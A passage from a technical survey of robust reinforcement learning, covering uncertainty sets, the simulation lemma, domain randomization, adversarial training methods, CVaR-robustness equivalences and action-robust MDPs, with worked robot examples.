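Without rectangularity, the best action in a state can depend on the distribution of starting states. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, a single unknown probability p governs two states, X and Y. The agent's best action in X earns 1 − p. In Y it can take a safe action that earns 0 or a gamble that earns 2p − 1. If the run always starts in Y, the agent should play safe, because p may be 0. If the run is equally likely to start in X or Y, the agent should gamble half the time in Y. This raises the guaranteed return from 0 to 0.25, because a high p lowers the return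 in X but raises the return from the gamble. No policy, with or without memory, is therefore optimal for every distribution of starting states.

Memory helps when nature must commit to one kernel and the agent can find out which. Suppose a machine has two buttons, one of which leads to a reward, and the wiring is fixed but unknown. An agent without memory can do no better than toss a coin at every visit, while one with memory can toss once, see whether the button leads to the reward, and press the correct button from then on. In Grand-Clément's version with γ = 0.9, memory raises the guaranteed return from about 2.4 to 4.3. The uncertainty set here is s-rectangular but not convex, because it contains only two kernels. If nature could also choose wiring that gives each button an even chance of leading to the reward, the agent would learn nothing from experience, and tossing a coin at every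 visit would again be optimal.

For (s,a)-rectangular sets, the open questions have been about speed. Repeated robust updates approach the solution but may never reach it exactly. *Policy iteration* alternates between evaluating the current policy and improving it, and stops at an exact solution. In *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs*, Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) study sets in which each transition probability may be off by at most a stated amount. They prove that, for a fixed discount factor, the number of arithmetic operations policy iteration needs grows only polynomially with the numbers of states and actions, however many digits the probabilities have. Earlier researchers had proved this for ordinary MDPs and for turn-based games. The result for games does not imply the new one, because translating a robust MDP into such a game requires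 one action for every corner of each uncertainty set, and the number of corners can grow exponentially.

Their proof tracks how much probability nature still has to shift between two next states to reach its worst case. This amount must halve after a certain number of rounds, and a combinatorial lemma limits how many times it can halve. (Aletheia, a mathematics agent at Google DeepMind, independently found a stronger version of the underlying theorem shortly afterwards.) The number of policy improvements is at most proportional to states × actions × log(1 − γ)/log γ. The last factor is about 460 for γ = 0.99 and 6,900 for γ = 0.999, so the bound weakens quickly for far-sighted agents. Robots also rarely have a small number of states. Dividing each coordinate of a twelve-dimensional state into ten intervals gives 10¹² states, and a bound polynomial in that number is of little practical use.

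### The simulation lemma

Designers who ignore uncertainty altogether still have a guarantee if their model is nearly right. The *simulation lemma* limits how much a policy's value can differ between two kernels, for instance a simulator's and the real world's. Let every state carry a reward between 0 and 1. Fix a policy, and let P(s'|s) and Q(s'|s) be the probabilities of moving from s to s' under that policy with each kernel. Suppose the two distributions are within total variation distance δ in every state. The immediate rewards cancel, so the difference in value comes only from the next states:

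V_P(s) − V_Q(s) = γ Σₛ' [P(s'|s) − Q(s'|s)] V_P(s') + γ Σₛ' Q(s'|s) [V_P(s') − V_Q(s')]

Shifting probability δ between states changes an average of V_P by at most δ times the gap between its highest and lowest values. All values lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so the sum containing P − Q is at most δ/(1 − γ). The other sum is an average of differences in value, so it cannot exceed the largest such difference, D. Hence D ≤ γδ/(1 − γ) + γD, and rearranging gives

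D ≤ γδ/(1 − γ)²

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) reflects how much a single wrong transition can reduce the return, and the other reflects the number of steps at which one can occur. Asadi and colleagues split the error the same way in their proof.

With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 99 on a scale from 0 to 100, and to guarantee a loss of at most 10 the kernels would have to agree to within about 0.001. Like the total variation bound for false observations, it is loose because it must cover environments in which one wrong step forfeits all later reward. The derivation also shows that a larger error is tolerable when states differ less in value. If the agent can recover from any mistake, so that no two states differ in value by more than 5, the same δ of 0.01 gives a loss of at most 0.99 × 0.01 × 5/0.01, or about 5. Making falls recoverable may therefore help more than refining the simulator.

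### Domain randomization as an average

Neither the robust Bellman equation nor the simulation lemma is how most engineers prepare a robot for unknown dynamics. They use *domain randomization*. They choose a distribution ρ over simulator parameters ω, such as mass and friction, draw a fresh ω for each training episode, and maximise the average return:

max over π of E[R(π, P_ω)], with ω drawn from ρ

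*Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026) points out that domain randomization optimises the average case, not the worst. Suppose there are 20 equally likely friction values. Policy A returns 100 at 19 of them and 0 at the last, while policy B returns 80 at all of them. A scores higher under randomization because its mean return is 95, but B scores higher under the robust objective because its worst return is 80.

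Whether A or B is better depends on what the 20 values represent. If one robot crosses all 20 floors and a failure does no harm beyond the lost reward, A is the right choice. If a company sells robots to 20 warehouses, A leaves one customer with a useless robot. Risk measures, such as the mean over the worst tenth of cases, lie between the two objectives. The mean also depends on ρ, which is usually a convenient range rather than a measured frequency. B would have the higher mean if the bad friction value had a probability above 0.2.

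A high average gives a weak guarantee. If returns lie between 0 and 100 and average 95, the average shortfall from 100 is 5, so at most a tenth of the draws can fall short by 50 or more. But this guarantee holds only for draws from ρ, and designers who estimate the average from a test may miss a rare failure. A test with 100 random draws has a 37% chance of missing a failure band that covers 1% of the range.

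Randomization is popular because each training episode needs only one simulated run, with no search for a worst case, and because it works with a neural network and a continuous state. It also avoids training on a floor that is polished under the wheels and rough under the crate, because all states share the same parameters. However, Kim and Sreenath (2026) note in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* that a kernel that stays fixed for a whole episode is a weaker challenge than a rectangular one, which nature can choose separately for each state and action.

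### Learned opponents

In 2017, Pinto and colleagues introduced *robust adversarial reinforcement learning* (RARL), which searches for hard cases instead of drawing them at random. A second neural network takes the simulated robot's state as input and applies forces to its body, for example at its feet. The two networks play a zero-sum game, so the opponent loses whatever reward the robot gains. Training alternates between improving the robot's policy against a fixed opponent and improving the opponent against a fixed policy.

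Forces can mimic errors in the dynamics. A torso one kilogram heavier than in the simulator adds about 10 newtons of downward force, so a robot trained to walk under a 10-newton downward pull is partly prepared for the extra weight. The limit on the opponent's force thus acts as the uncertainty set. This set can omit important faults, such as a knee motor that responds too slowly, which no moderate push at the feet can mimic. Even inside the set, the method doesn't guarantee robustness, because the opponent learns only the attacks it happens to find in training. Kim and Sreenath add that training in such games is often unstable.

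Their alternative, robust adversarial policy optimization (RAPO), computes the worst case more directly. It uses an uncertainty set based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how surprising samples from one distribution would be to someone who expected another. The set contains every distribution p whose divergence from the nominal p̂ is at most ε. Finding the worst p looks like a search over infinitely many distributions, but a standard duality result reduces it to a search over one number, η:

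min over p of E_p[V] = max over η ≥ 0 of { −(1/η) log E_p̂[exp(−ηV)] − ε/η }

The worst distribution multiplies each nominal probability by exp(−ηV) and rescales, which shifts probability toward outcomes with low V. In the short corridor, η = 0.05 raises the chance of the stairwell from 0.05 to about 0.19. In the long corridor, the nominal chance is 0, so it stays at 0. Solving for the best η at every step would be slow, so a small network learns to predict it.

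RAPO also trains on a collection of simulators with different masses, frictions and motor strengths. It scores each simulator by how well the current policy performs in it and multiplies that simulator's sampling weight by exp(−β × score). With β = 0, this is ordinary domain randomization. As β grows, training concentrates on the simulators where the policy performs worst, and a second KL limit prevents it from using only those.

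Kim and Sreenath tested the method on a simulated drone that had to move a load on a cable along a set path. In training, the load weighed up to 0.25 kg and the cable was up to 0.5 m long. In the harder test, both limits and the range of random forces doubled. They compared the method with RARL, EPOpt (which trains on the worst-performing fraction of sampled simulators), and a standard training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), with and without domain randomization.

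| Method | Crashes, harder test | Error, harder test (cm) | Error, training conditions (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPO | 0% | 9.4 | 7.6 |
| PPO with randomization | 12% | 14.6 | 7.8 |
| EPOpt | 16% | 13.9 | 9.1 |
| RARL | 25% | 15.2 | 8.4 |
| PPO | 40% | 18.2 | 7.5 |

RAPO has clearly lower tracking errors than its rivals, and these errors leave out episodes that ended in a crash, which makes the rivals look better than they are. The crash rates are weaker evidence because Kim and Sreenath report only 20 episodes. A method with a true crash rate of 12% would complete 20 episodes without a crash about 8% of the time.

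The theory behind RAPO does not fully explain its success outside the training range. In a deterministic simulator, a robot with an unfamiliar mass generally moves to a next state that none of the training simulators would produce. That state has nominal probability zero, so the KL divergence is infinite and the uncertainty set excludes the test dynamics. RAPO also held up on Walker2d at masses well outside the training range, but the evidence for this robustness is only experimental.

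### Where uncertainty sets come from

The most principled way to choose an uncertainty set is to estimate it from data. If a robot has tried *forward* 100 times and succeeded 90 times, a 95% confidence interval for the success probability runs from about 0.84 to 0.96. Grand-Clément shows that if a set built from such intervals contains the true kernel with some probability, the robust policy achieves at least its worst-case return with at least that probability, because the true kernel cannot be worse than the worst kernel in a set that contains it. But the set contains the true kernel only if every interval contains its true probability. With 1,000 state-action pairs and separate 95% intervals, about 50 intervals will miss. Making each interval roughly twice as wide brings the chance of any miss below 5%, but lowers the guaranteed return.

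Data collected under one set of conditions cannot provide an uncertainty set for different conditions. The corridor robot's success probability interval, from 0.84 to 0.96, guarantees it a return of 7.66 from cell 7. If all 100 trials took place on a dry floor and someone then waxes it, the success probability falls to 0.5 and the return to 6.36, below the guarantee. More trials on the dry floor would increase the shortfall, because they would narrow the interval around 0.9.

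Other uncertainty sets come from judgement or tuning. Herremans and colleagues measure uncertainty by how far the next state might move, which avoids the problem with zero probabilities. They leave a trained policy unchanged and add a planner that looks ahead in a learned model of the environment. At each imagined step, the planner shifts the predicted state, within a radius, in the direction that most lowers its value, then chooses actions that still work well. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with an altered torso mass, robustness improved as the radius grew, until the radius became too large and performance fell. Engineers can find a good radius this way, but only for the changes they thought to test. The method also has no formal guarantee, because its value estimates come from the undisturbed environment.

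An uncertainty set that narrowly misses the true kernel remains mostly useful. If the true kernel is within total variation distance δ of some member of the set, the simulation lemma implies that the policy's return falls at most γδ/(1 − γ)² below the guaranteed one, again for rewards between 0 and 1. But a set that guards against the wrong danger can be worse than none. At the junction, suppose the designers assume that the long corridor has no stairwell, and send the robot that way to avoid the stairs in the short one. If builders then open a stairwell in the long corridor that catches the robot one time in ten, and its chance of reaching the door drops by the same amount, the robust policy's return is 2.5. A robot that trusted the nominal model would take the short corridor and get 6.2.

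## Three meanings of uncertain dynamics

A range of possible slip rates can describe quite different situations. The rate may be constant but unknown, as on a floor of unfamiliar material, or it may change from hour to hour as people spill things and mop them up. Even a floor with a precisely known slip rate is uncertain in one sense, because nobody can predict the next step. Suppose a robot must take ten steps without slipping:

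| Slip rate | Calculation | Chance of ten clean steps |
|---|---|---|
| Known to be 0.1 | 0.9¹⁰ | 0.349 |
| Constant, with equal odds of being 0 or 0.2 | ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.8¹⁰ | 0.554 |
| Chosen by an adversary from 0 to 0.2 | 0.8¹⁰ | 0.107 |

When the rate is known, the only uncertainty is *aleatoric*, the randomness that remains even when the model is known. A constant but unknown rate adds *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from not knowing which model is correct. If an adversary chooses the rate, designers have no probabilities for its values, so they plan for the worst value in the range.

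The slip rate averages 0.1 in both of the first two rows, but the answers differ because an uncertain rate that stays constant across steps makes their outcomes correlated. Half of the possible floors never cause a slip, and those floors account for most of the 0.554. If the rate switched at random between 0 and 0.2 before every step, each step would avoid a slip with probability 0.9 and the answer would again be 0.349.

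The same link can also make simultaneous failures more likely. If ten robots each take one step on the same floor, the chance that all ten slip is one in ten billion at a known rate of 0.1, but about one in 20 million if the rate is equally likely to be 0 or 0.2. Designers who rely on backups therefore shouldn't replace an unknown rate with its average.

### Learning which model is true

If a floor has a known slip rate of 0.1 per step, the chance of slipping on the next step is still 0.1 after ten steps without a slip. If the rate is unknown but equally likely to be 0 or 0.2, those ten steps raise the probability that it is 0 from 0.5 to 0.90, and the chance of slipping on the next step falls from 0.1 to about 0.02.

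*Bayes-adaptive planning* accounts for such learning in advance. It adds the agent's belief, here the probability that the floor is safe, to the state. The agent averages the transition probabilities over its belief and updates the belief by Bayes' rule after each step. This gives an ordinary MDP with a known kernel, in which an action can be worth taking for the information it yields. The resulting policy has memory because the belief depends on what has happened so far.

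Suppose the robot could also take a detour that succeeds half the time, and could first take five practice steps where a slip does no harm. If it practises, then crosses only if it never slipped and otherwise takes the detour, it succeeds with probability 0.686, compared with 0.554 if it crosses at once. If the slip rate is known to be 0.1, practice teaches the robot nothing, and the detour is the best choice. A designer who wants a guarantee for every rate from 0 to 0.2 should also choose the detour, because no policy succeeds more than half the time when the rate is 0.2.

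Maximising average return over a set of possible models can be harder than maximising worst-case return. Grand-Clément notes that the average problem is NP-hard even with just two candidate kernels, whereas robust updates solve convex (s,a)-rectangular problems efficiently. Suilen and colleagues describe one approach to the average problem, which treats the identity of the true model as a hidden part of the state and uses methods for partially observable MDPs. Domain randomization has the same objective when each episode keeps one set of parameters. A policy with memory can then infer during an episode which simulator it is in, while a memoryless policy has to use one compromise for all of them.

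Robust MDPs can also handle ignorance if the uncertainty set comes from data. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2025) uses them this way, with guarantees that hold with high probability. Ten slips in 100 steps are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a slip rate of up to about 0.16, so the guaranteed chance of ten steps without a slip is about 0.17. With 1,000 slips in 10,000 steps, the guarantee rises to about 0.33. If the true rate is 0.1, no amount of data can justify a guarantee above 0.349, because the remaining risk is chance. Past data also do not limit a rate that can change, as in the waxed floor example.

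Large systems need a lot of data because every transition probability has its own margin of error. Schnitzer and colleagues reduce the amount needed by splitting the state into parts. A network of ten computers, each either working or broken, has 1,024 joint states, but whether one computer fails may depend only on its own state and its neighbours' states. Learning a separate uncertainty set for each computer can cut the required data by orders of magnitude.

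*Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) scores a policy by its average value over the most pessimistic part of the agent's beliefs about the transition kernel. The resulting penalty for uncertainty about the model shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N data points, so a hundred times more data cuts it to about a tenth.

### Tail risk as a limited adversary

More data cannot remove randomness in the dynamics, but a designer can choose a policy whose worst runs have higher returns. A common objective is *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction α of runs. At α = 1 it is the expected return, and as α approaches 0 it approaches the worst possible return.

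Suppose that, at the junction with two corridors, the robot gets a return of 10 if it reaches the door, 0 if it gets stuck and −20 if it falls down the stairs, with no penalty for entering either corridor. The short corridor leads to these outcomes with probabilities 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. The long one leads to the door with probability 0.80 and otherwise leaves the robot stuck. Both have an average return of 8. In the worst tenth of runs through the short corridor, the robot falls half the time and gets stuck half the time, so that corridor's CVaR at α = 0.1 is −10. The long corridor's CVaR is 0.

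An adversary that can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1/α gives the same numbers. If that limit is ten, the adversary can raise the chances of falling and of getting stuck in the short corridor from 0.05 to 0.5 each, which makes the expected return −10. In the long corridor, it can make getting stuck certain, which makes the return 0.

In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) extend this to whole runs. The probability of a run is the product of its transition probabilities, so an adversary can change it by multiplying the probability of any step. They prove that the CVaR of the total cost equals the expected cost under the worst such changes, provided that the product of the multipliers along any run is at most 1/α. A large increase at one step therefore leaves less room for increases at the others. Grand-Clément adds that the adversary's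 transition probabilities may have to depend on the whole history. For example, an adversary that singles out the runs with the most slips must take into account how many slips have already happened.

*Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes* (Osogami, 2012) proves an equivalence for a different objective, which applies CVaR at every step to the value of the remaining steps. In the equivalent robust problem, an adversary may multiply each transition probability by up to 1/α at every step, regardless of its earlier choices. This is an (s,a)-rectangular robust MDP, which the robust Bellman update can solve. With a known slip rate of 0.1 and α = 0.5, the adversary can choose any slip rate from 0 to 0.2 at each step. The score of 0.107 for an adversarial floor is therefore also the score that a planner using this risk-averse objective gives to a floor with a known slip rate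 of 0.1.

Chow and colleagues describe their limit on the whole run as much less conservative than a limit on each step, but that depends on the task. The next table uses a known slip rate of 0.1 and α = 0.5. Where the table counts slips, the robot gets up and continues after each one.

| Quantity | Average | CVaR of the whole run | CVaR at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of ten clean steps | 0.349 | 0 | 0.107 |
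| Slips in 10 steps | 1 | 1.7 | 2 |
| Slips in 100 steps | 10 | 12.4 | 20 |

Good and bad luck partly cancel over a long run, so even the worst half of runs contain few extra slips. Applying CVaR at every step removes this cancellation and doubles the expected number of slips, however long the run. But when a single slip ruins the run, applying CVaR to whole runs is more pessimistic than applying it at every step. About 65% of ten-step runs contain a slip, so the worst half all fail, while the robot still has a 0.107 chance of success against the step-by-step adversary.

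Osogami also covers an older risk-averse objective, minimising the expected exponential of the total cost. This corresponds to an adversary that has no fixed limit on how far it can move from the nominal kernel, but is penalised according to the KL divergence from it.

### Where the equivalence stops

Both forms of CVaR, like a KL uncertainty set, give zero probability to any outcome that is impossible under the nominal model, such as a stairwell in the long corridor. An agent that optimises CVaR is therefore robust to errors in the probabilities its model gives to possible outcomes, but not to outcomes missing from the model.

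The equivalence also does not reflect how much the designers know. If a million test steps confirm a slip rate of 0.1, an uncertainty set built from the data shrinks almost to a point. But an agent with α = 0.5 remains as cautious as before, because α measures its aversion to bad luck.

Finding the best policy for the CVaR of a whole run is harder than evaluating a given policy. Chow and colleagues proposed an algorithm that adds the remaining risk level to the state and updates values as in an ordinary MDP. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) shows with a small example that this algorithm can give the wrong answer, however finely it divides the risk levels.

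In one example, an agent starts in one of two states with equal probability. In the first, it receives 10. In the second, it can play safe and receive 0, or gamble for 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4. At α = 0.5, playing safe has a CVaR of 0 and gambling has a CVaR of −14, so the correct optimum is 0. The algorithm returns 4 because it lets the agent choose its action after the adversary has divided its budget between the two states. The division worst for a safe agent would give a gambler 40, and the one worst for a gambler would give a safe agent 6. An agent that could respond to the division would always get at least 4, but a real agent must choose its policy beforehand.

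The error is dangerous because it makes a policy look safer than it is. It affects the algorithm, but the equivalence still holds for any given policy. Hau and colleagues note that methods tracking the reward accumulated so far avoid the problem. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) proves that in some MDPs no single policy on the enlarged state space is optimal for every starting risk level. It recommends training a separate policy for each risk level a designer cares about.

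Osogami's objective avoids this failure because the risk-averse and robust problems have the same Bellman equation and the same optimal actions. However, its score depends on when the agent learns the random outcomes, as well as on the possible returns. For example, ten steps with a slip rate of 0.1 succeed with probability 0.349. At α = 0.5, they score 0.107, while a single lottery draw with the same success probability scores 0. Grand-Clément notes that, under fairly general assumptions, the average and the worst case are the only "coherent" risk measures, a standard class that includes CVaR, that avoid this dependence on timing.

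### Whether nature chooses once or at every step

The weight of a robot's load usually stays the same throughout a run, while the wind can change from moment to moment. A robust MDP can represent the first case by having nature choose one transition kernel for the whole run, and the second by letting it choose again at every step. Iyengar's 2005 paper called these *static* and *dynamic* uncertainty. According to Suilen and colleagues, he proved that the worst-case value is the same under both for (s,a)-rectangular problems with discounted rewards.

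This is because nature faces an ordinary MDP once the agent has fixed a memoryless policy. Nature's states are the agent's state-action pairs, its actions are the distributions in 𝒫(s,a), and its objective is to minimise the agent's return. Like any ordinary MDP, this one has a deterministic, memoryless optimal policy, so nature gains nothing by choosing different distributions on different visits to the same state-action pair. On the slippery floor, it picks a rate of 0.2 at every step whether or not it may vary the rate. Grand-Clément extends the result to agents with memory and shows that memory cannot improve the guarantee even when nature must commit to one kernel.

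Memory can still improve the return on a floor other than the worst one. The robot that practises first always succeeds when the slip rate is 0, but when the rate is 0.2 it succeeds only 37% of the time, compared with 50% for the detour. Whether that is a good trade depends on how likely the designers think each floor is, and an uncertainty set does not include those probabilities.

Without rectangularity, a changing nature can do more damage than a fixed one, for example by making the warehouse floor slippery for driving and rough for pushing. Grand-Clément proves that letting nature choose after it sees each state and action has the same effect as enlarging the uncertainty set until it is (s,a)-rectangular. Rectangularity is therefore a reasonable assumption for disturbances that change over time, such as wind, but it is pessimistic for fixed quantities such as the weight of a load.

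The worst-case return can be much lower when nature may change the kernel at each step than when it must keep one fixed. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, there are two states, and the agent has a single action and earns 1 each time it stays in the same state. One kernel always sends it to the first state, another always sends it to the second, and nature may also mix them. If nature alternates between the two kernels, the agent changes state every time and earns nothing. If nature must keep one kernel or mixture, the worst return is about 5 with γ = 0.9.

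Planning can also be simpler when nature can change the dynamics at every step. If someone may rewire the two buttons of the earlier example before each press, past presses give no information about the next one, and tossing a coin every time is optimal. All these results assume that the agent sees the true state. Under partial observation, the timing of nature's choice can matter even for rectangular sets.

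### Planning for chance and ignorance together

CVaR under an estimated model can miss risks where data are scarce. If a car has crossed a dangerous spot ten times without crashing, the most direct estimate of the crash probability is zero, and CVaR computed from that estimate ignores the possibility of a crash. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) replaces the single estimate with a *credal set*, a set of probability distributions that remain plausible given the data. The agent chooses the action with the best CVaR under the least favourable distribution in the set.

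A standard 95% upper limit on the crash probability shows how the two kinds of caution combine. It is simpler than the paper's credal sets but works on the same principle. The last column gives the share of the worst tenth of crossings that end in a crash if the true probability equals that limit.

| Crossings, none with a crash | Direct estimate | 95% upper limit | Crashes in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
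| 10 | 0 | 0.26 | 100% |
| 100 | 0 | 0.03 | 30% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.003 | 3% |

The upper limit falls with more data, while the factor of ten from CVaR stays the same. A cautious driver would therefore avoid the spot at first and might use it after a thousand safe crossings. An agent that relied on the direct estimate would use it from the start.

The paper tests this idea on a simulated car that must reach a target cell on a grid, with a risky shortcut through a hazard. The agent with a credal set avoided the shortcut both before it had seen any crash and after it had learned the crash probability, when CVaR alone was enough to reject it. An agent with the same CVaR objective but a single estimated model drove unsafely while it had few observations of the hazard, so the difference came from the credal set. But the test favours caution, because the agents had plenty of data about every cell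 except the hazard. In a real city, many unfamiliar streets are safe, and an agent that avoids them all would make needless detours.

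## When a guarantee against one kind of error covers the other

Once the designers have fixed a policy, every false reading has the same effect as some change in the environment's response. A guarantee over a large enough set of transition kernels and rewards therefore also covers observation errors, such as those from a cheap scanner. This rule breaks down when the designers still have to choose the policy. It also does not work in reverse, so a policy certified against false readings may still be unsafe on a waxed floor.

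### From a false reading to a changed kernel

When a robot with a memoryless policy π is in state s and an adversary reports ŝ, only the distribution of its action changes, from π(·|s) to π(·|ŝ). An adversary that left the reading alone but tampered with the command on its way to the motors could produce exactly the same actions. The amount of tampering it needs depends on how far the policy's action distribution moves:

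β(s) = the largest TV between π(·|s) and π(·|ŝ), for any ŝ in B(s)

Every observation adversary is therefore also an action adversary that shifts the distribution of executed actions in s by at most β(s).

A *coupling* turns this action adversary into a transition adversary. Coupling two distributions means drawing from both at once, in a way that makes the draws agree as often as possible. Let a be the action the policy would have taken on a true reading, drawn from π(·|s), and let a' be the action it takes on the false one, drawn from π(·|ŝ). A standard theorem guarantees a coupling in which a and a' differ with probability exactly equal to the total variation distance. Write κ(a'|a) for the probability of executing a' when the intended action was a, and define a new kernel:

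P̃(s'|s,a) = Σₐ' κ(a'|a) P(s'|s,a')

An agent that sees the true state and acts under P̃ has the same transition probabilities as an agent that sees ŝ and acts under P, because averaging κ over the intended actions gives π(·|ŝ). For each intended action a, P̃ differs from P only when a' differs from a, so the distance between the two kernels is at most the probability of a mismatch given a. Averaged over the policy's actions, this distance is at most β(s), which completes the proof.

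For example, suppose the policy goes forward with probability 0.9 and turns right with probability 0.1 in cell 7, but uses probabilities 0.2 and 0.8 in cell 8. If the scanner reports cell 8 when the robot is in cell 7, the coupling keeps every intended right turn and changes seven in nine intended forward moves into right turns. An intended forward move then reaches cell 8 with probability 0.2 instead of 0.9, a shift of 0.7. The policy chooses forward with probability 0.9, so the average shift is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, slightly below the budget of 0.7. The budget limits only this average, so the kernel of a rarely chosen action can change by much more than β(s).

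The rewards must shift too if they depend on the action. The reward is −1 for going forward and −5 for scraping the wall, so an intended *forward* now has an expected reward of about −4.1. With both shifts, the simulation lemma limits the loss to 2β/(1 − γ)² for rewards between −1 and 1, where β is the largest β(s). For γ near 1, this is almost the same as the bound that Zhang and colleagues proved directly.

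The set of kernels that false readings can produce depends on the policy. For a deterministic policy that reads state s as ŝ, *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the changed kernel as P(s'|s,π(ŝ)). If the policy takes the same action in s and ŝ, the kernel is unchanged. Otherwise, the whole next-state distribution is replaced by the one for π(ŝ). A single uncertainty set fixed in advance, as in a robust MDP, therefore cannot describe the same sensor fault for every policy.

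An uncertainty set can also easily leave out the fault. *Adversarial Robustness Verification and Attack Synthesis in Stochastic Systems* (Oakley, Oprea and Tripakis, 2021) studies the Markov chain that results when a fixed deterministic policy runs in an MDP. Its adversaries may change the chain's transition probabilities by at most ε. The paper leaves aside adversaries that alter the policy, because swapping one action for another makes the chain jump from one set of probabilities to another, whereas the paper's adversaries change the probabilities continuously. A false reading causes the same kind of jump, so a set with ε = 0.1 may not contain the resulting chain. Some of the paper's adversaries are also "structure-preserving", which means they can change only transitions that the chain already has. A warehouse robot with a false position may drive into a stairwell that it would otherwise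 never enter. A structure-preserving set excludes that transition at any ε, and so does a KL set of any radius.

### Small errors in continuous states

Total variation distance is a poor measure for a robot that chooses a speed from a continuous range. If the controller commands 1.0 metre per second after one reading and 1.1 after another, the two action distributions do not overlap and their distance is 1, even though the robot moves almost the same way. The argument is more useful with a *Lipschitz constant*, which limits how fast a function's output can change with its input.

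Suppose a deterministic policy changes its action by at most L_π per unit of change in the reading, and the next state f(s,a) changes by at most L_a per unit of change in the action. If the reading is off by at most ε, then

|f(s,π(ŝ)) − f(s,π(s))| ≤ L_a |π(ŝ) − π(s)| ≤ L_a L_π ε

Suppose a robot stays in the middle of a corridor by commanding a sideways speed of 2 metres per second for every metre it is off centre, and issues a new command every tenth of a second. Here L_π is 2 and L_a is 0.1. A 5-centimetre error in its position reading changes the command by 0.1 metres per second and the next position by 1 centimetre. If the rewards depend only on position, a guarantee against any disturbance that moves the robot by up to 1 centimetre per step therefore covers every reading error of up to 5 centimetres.

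A neural network may react far more sharply. With an L_π of 200, the same 5 centimetres could shift the next position by a metre, and few disturbance guarantees cover a shift that large. Pedley and colleagues multiply the norms of the network's layers to get an upper bound on L_π, but this bound is often loose. A policy that switches abruptly from *forward* to *turn right* has no finite L_π.

In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025) study an adversary that adds a perturbation δ to each action, where no coordinate of δ may exceed a stated limit. If the limit is L_π ε, the adversary can reproduce the effect of any reading error of up to ε. Nie and colleagues find a fixed policy's worst-case value by repeatedly applying a Bellman operator that takes the worst δ at every step, much as the operator L takes the worst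 report. If further training changes L_π, the limit needed to cover a given sensor changes too.

### Action-robust MDPs

An action adversary can also have a budget that does not depend on the policy. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, define a *probabilistic action-robust MDP*, in which the agent's action goes through with probability 1 − α and an adversary substitutes any action it likes with probability α. If the agent chooses a and the adversary chooses b, the next-state distribution and the expected reward are

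(1 − α) P(·|s,a) + α P(·|s,b) and (1 − α) r(s,a) + α r(s,b)

The proof that this is a robust MDP only redescribes the game, with nature choosing the kernel and reward that b would produce instead of the adversary choosing b. The set of these models is convex if b may be random, and rectangular because the adversary chooses b separately in each state. The best policy against the adversary is therefore also the best policy against the worst model in the set. However, the paper's formula minimizes over kernels and rewards independently. Nature could then pair the kernel of one b with the reward of another, which would make it stronger than the adversary, so the equivalence holds only if both come from the same b.

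In the corridor, if the adversary acts only in cell 7, with α = 0.1, and turns the robot into the wall whenever it can, an intended *forward* reaches cell 8 with probability 0.81. Its expected reward falls from −1 to −1.4, and the value of cell 7 drops from 7.80 to 7.10. Changing the transition kernel but not the reward would give 7.59, which underestimates the loss in value by more than two thirds.

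Tessler and colleagues also prove that some deterministic policy is optimal. The reason is visible in the Bellman equation, where the choices of the agent and the adversary appear in separate terms:

V(s) = (1 − α) maxₐ Q(s,a) + α min_b Q(s,b)

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, derive the same equation for tasks with a fixed number of steps. They also note that the executed policy stays within total variation distance α of the intended one. The adversary can reach every distribution within that distance if the intended policy is deterministic, but not if it is randomised, because it must take probability from each of the agent's actions in proportion to how likely that action is. If the agent goes forward with probability 0.9 and turns right otherwise, an adversary with α = 0.1 can lower the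 chance of *forward* to 0.81, but not to 0.80.

This model covers occasional sensor faults for every memoryless policy at once. Suppose a scanner gives a false reading on at most one step in ten, whatever has happened before. When the reading is false, the agent takes an action that the adversary could have substituted. An action-robust guarantee with α = 0.1 therefore holds for this scanner, without computing β(s). The guarantee may be pessimistic, because the adversary can substitute actions that the policy would never take on any reading. It also does not cover the glass panel, which falsifies the reading every time the robot is in cell 7.

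Tessler and colleagues contrast this with a *noisy action-robust MDP*, in which the adversary interferes at every step but only slightly. The executed action is (1 − α)a + αb, a weighted average of the agent's action a and the adversary's action b. The agent may now need to randomise. In their example there is one state, actions lie between −1 and 1, and the reward is the square of the executed action. If α = 0.1 and the agent always plays 1, the adversary plays −1, the executed action is 0.8 and the reward is 0.64. If the agent instead plays −1 or 1 with equal probability, the expected reward is 0.81 + 0.01b², which the adversary minimises at 0.81 by playing b = 0.

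Flipping a coin helps the agent only because the adversary chooses b before seeing the result. An adversary that saw the agent's action could always perturb it in the opposite direction and hold the reward at 0.64. In robust MDP terms, one choice of b changes the outcomes of all the agent's actions together, so the noisy version is s-rectangular but not (s,a)-rectangular. In the probabilistic version, seeing the agent's action would not help the adversary, because the worst b is the same for every a.

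Both versions also gave some protection against changes in the dynamics that neither describes exactly. Tessler and colleagues trained simulated robots against each adversary and tested them with body masses not used in training. In most tasks, both kinds of training beat an ordinary baseline, even without any perturbation. On a pole-balancing task, however, the agent trained against the probabilistic adversary did worse than the baseline, possibly because the adversary was too strong for it to learn the task. The theoretical guarantees do not cover changes in mass, since a heavier robot may respond in ways that no substituted action would produce.

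### Two policies that each withstand only one error

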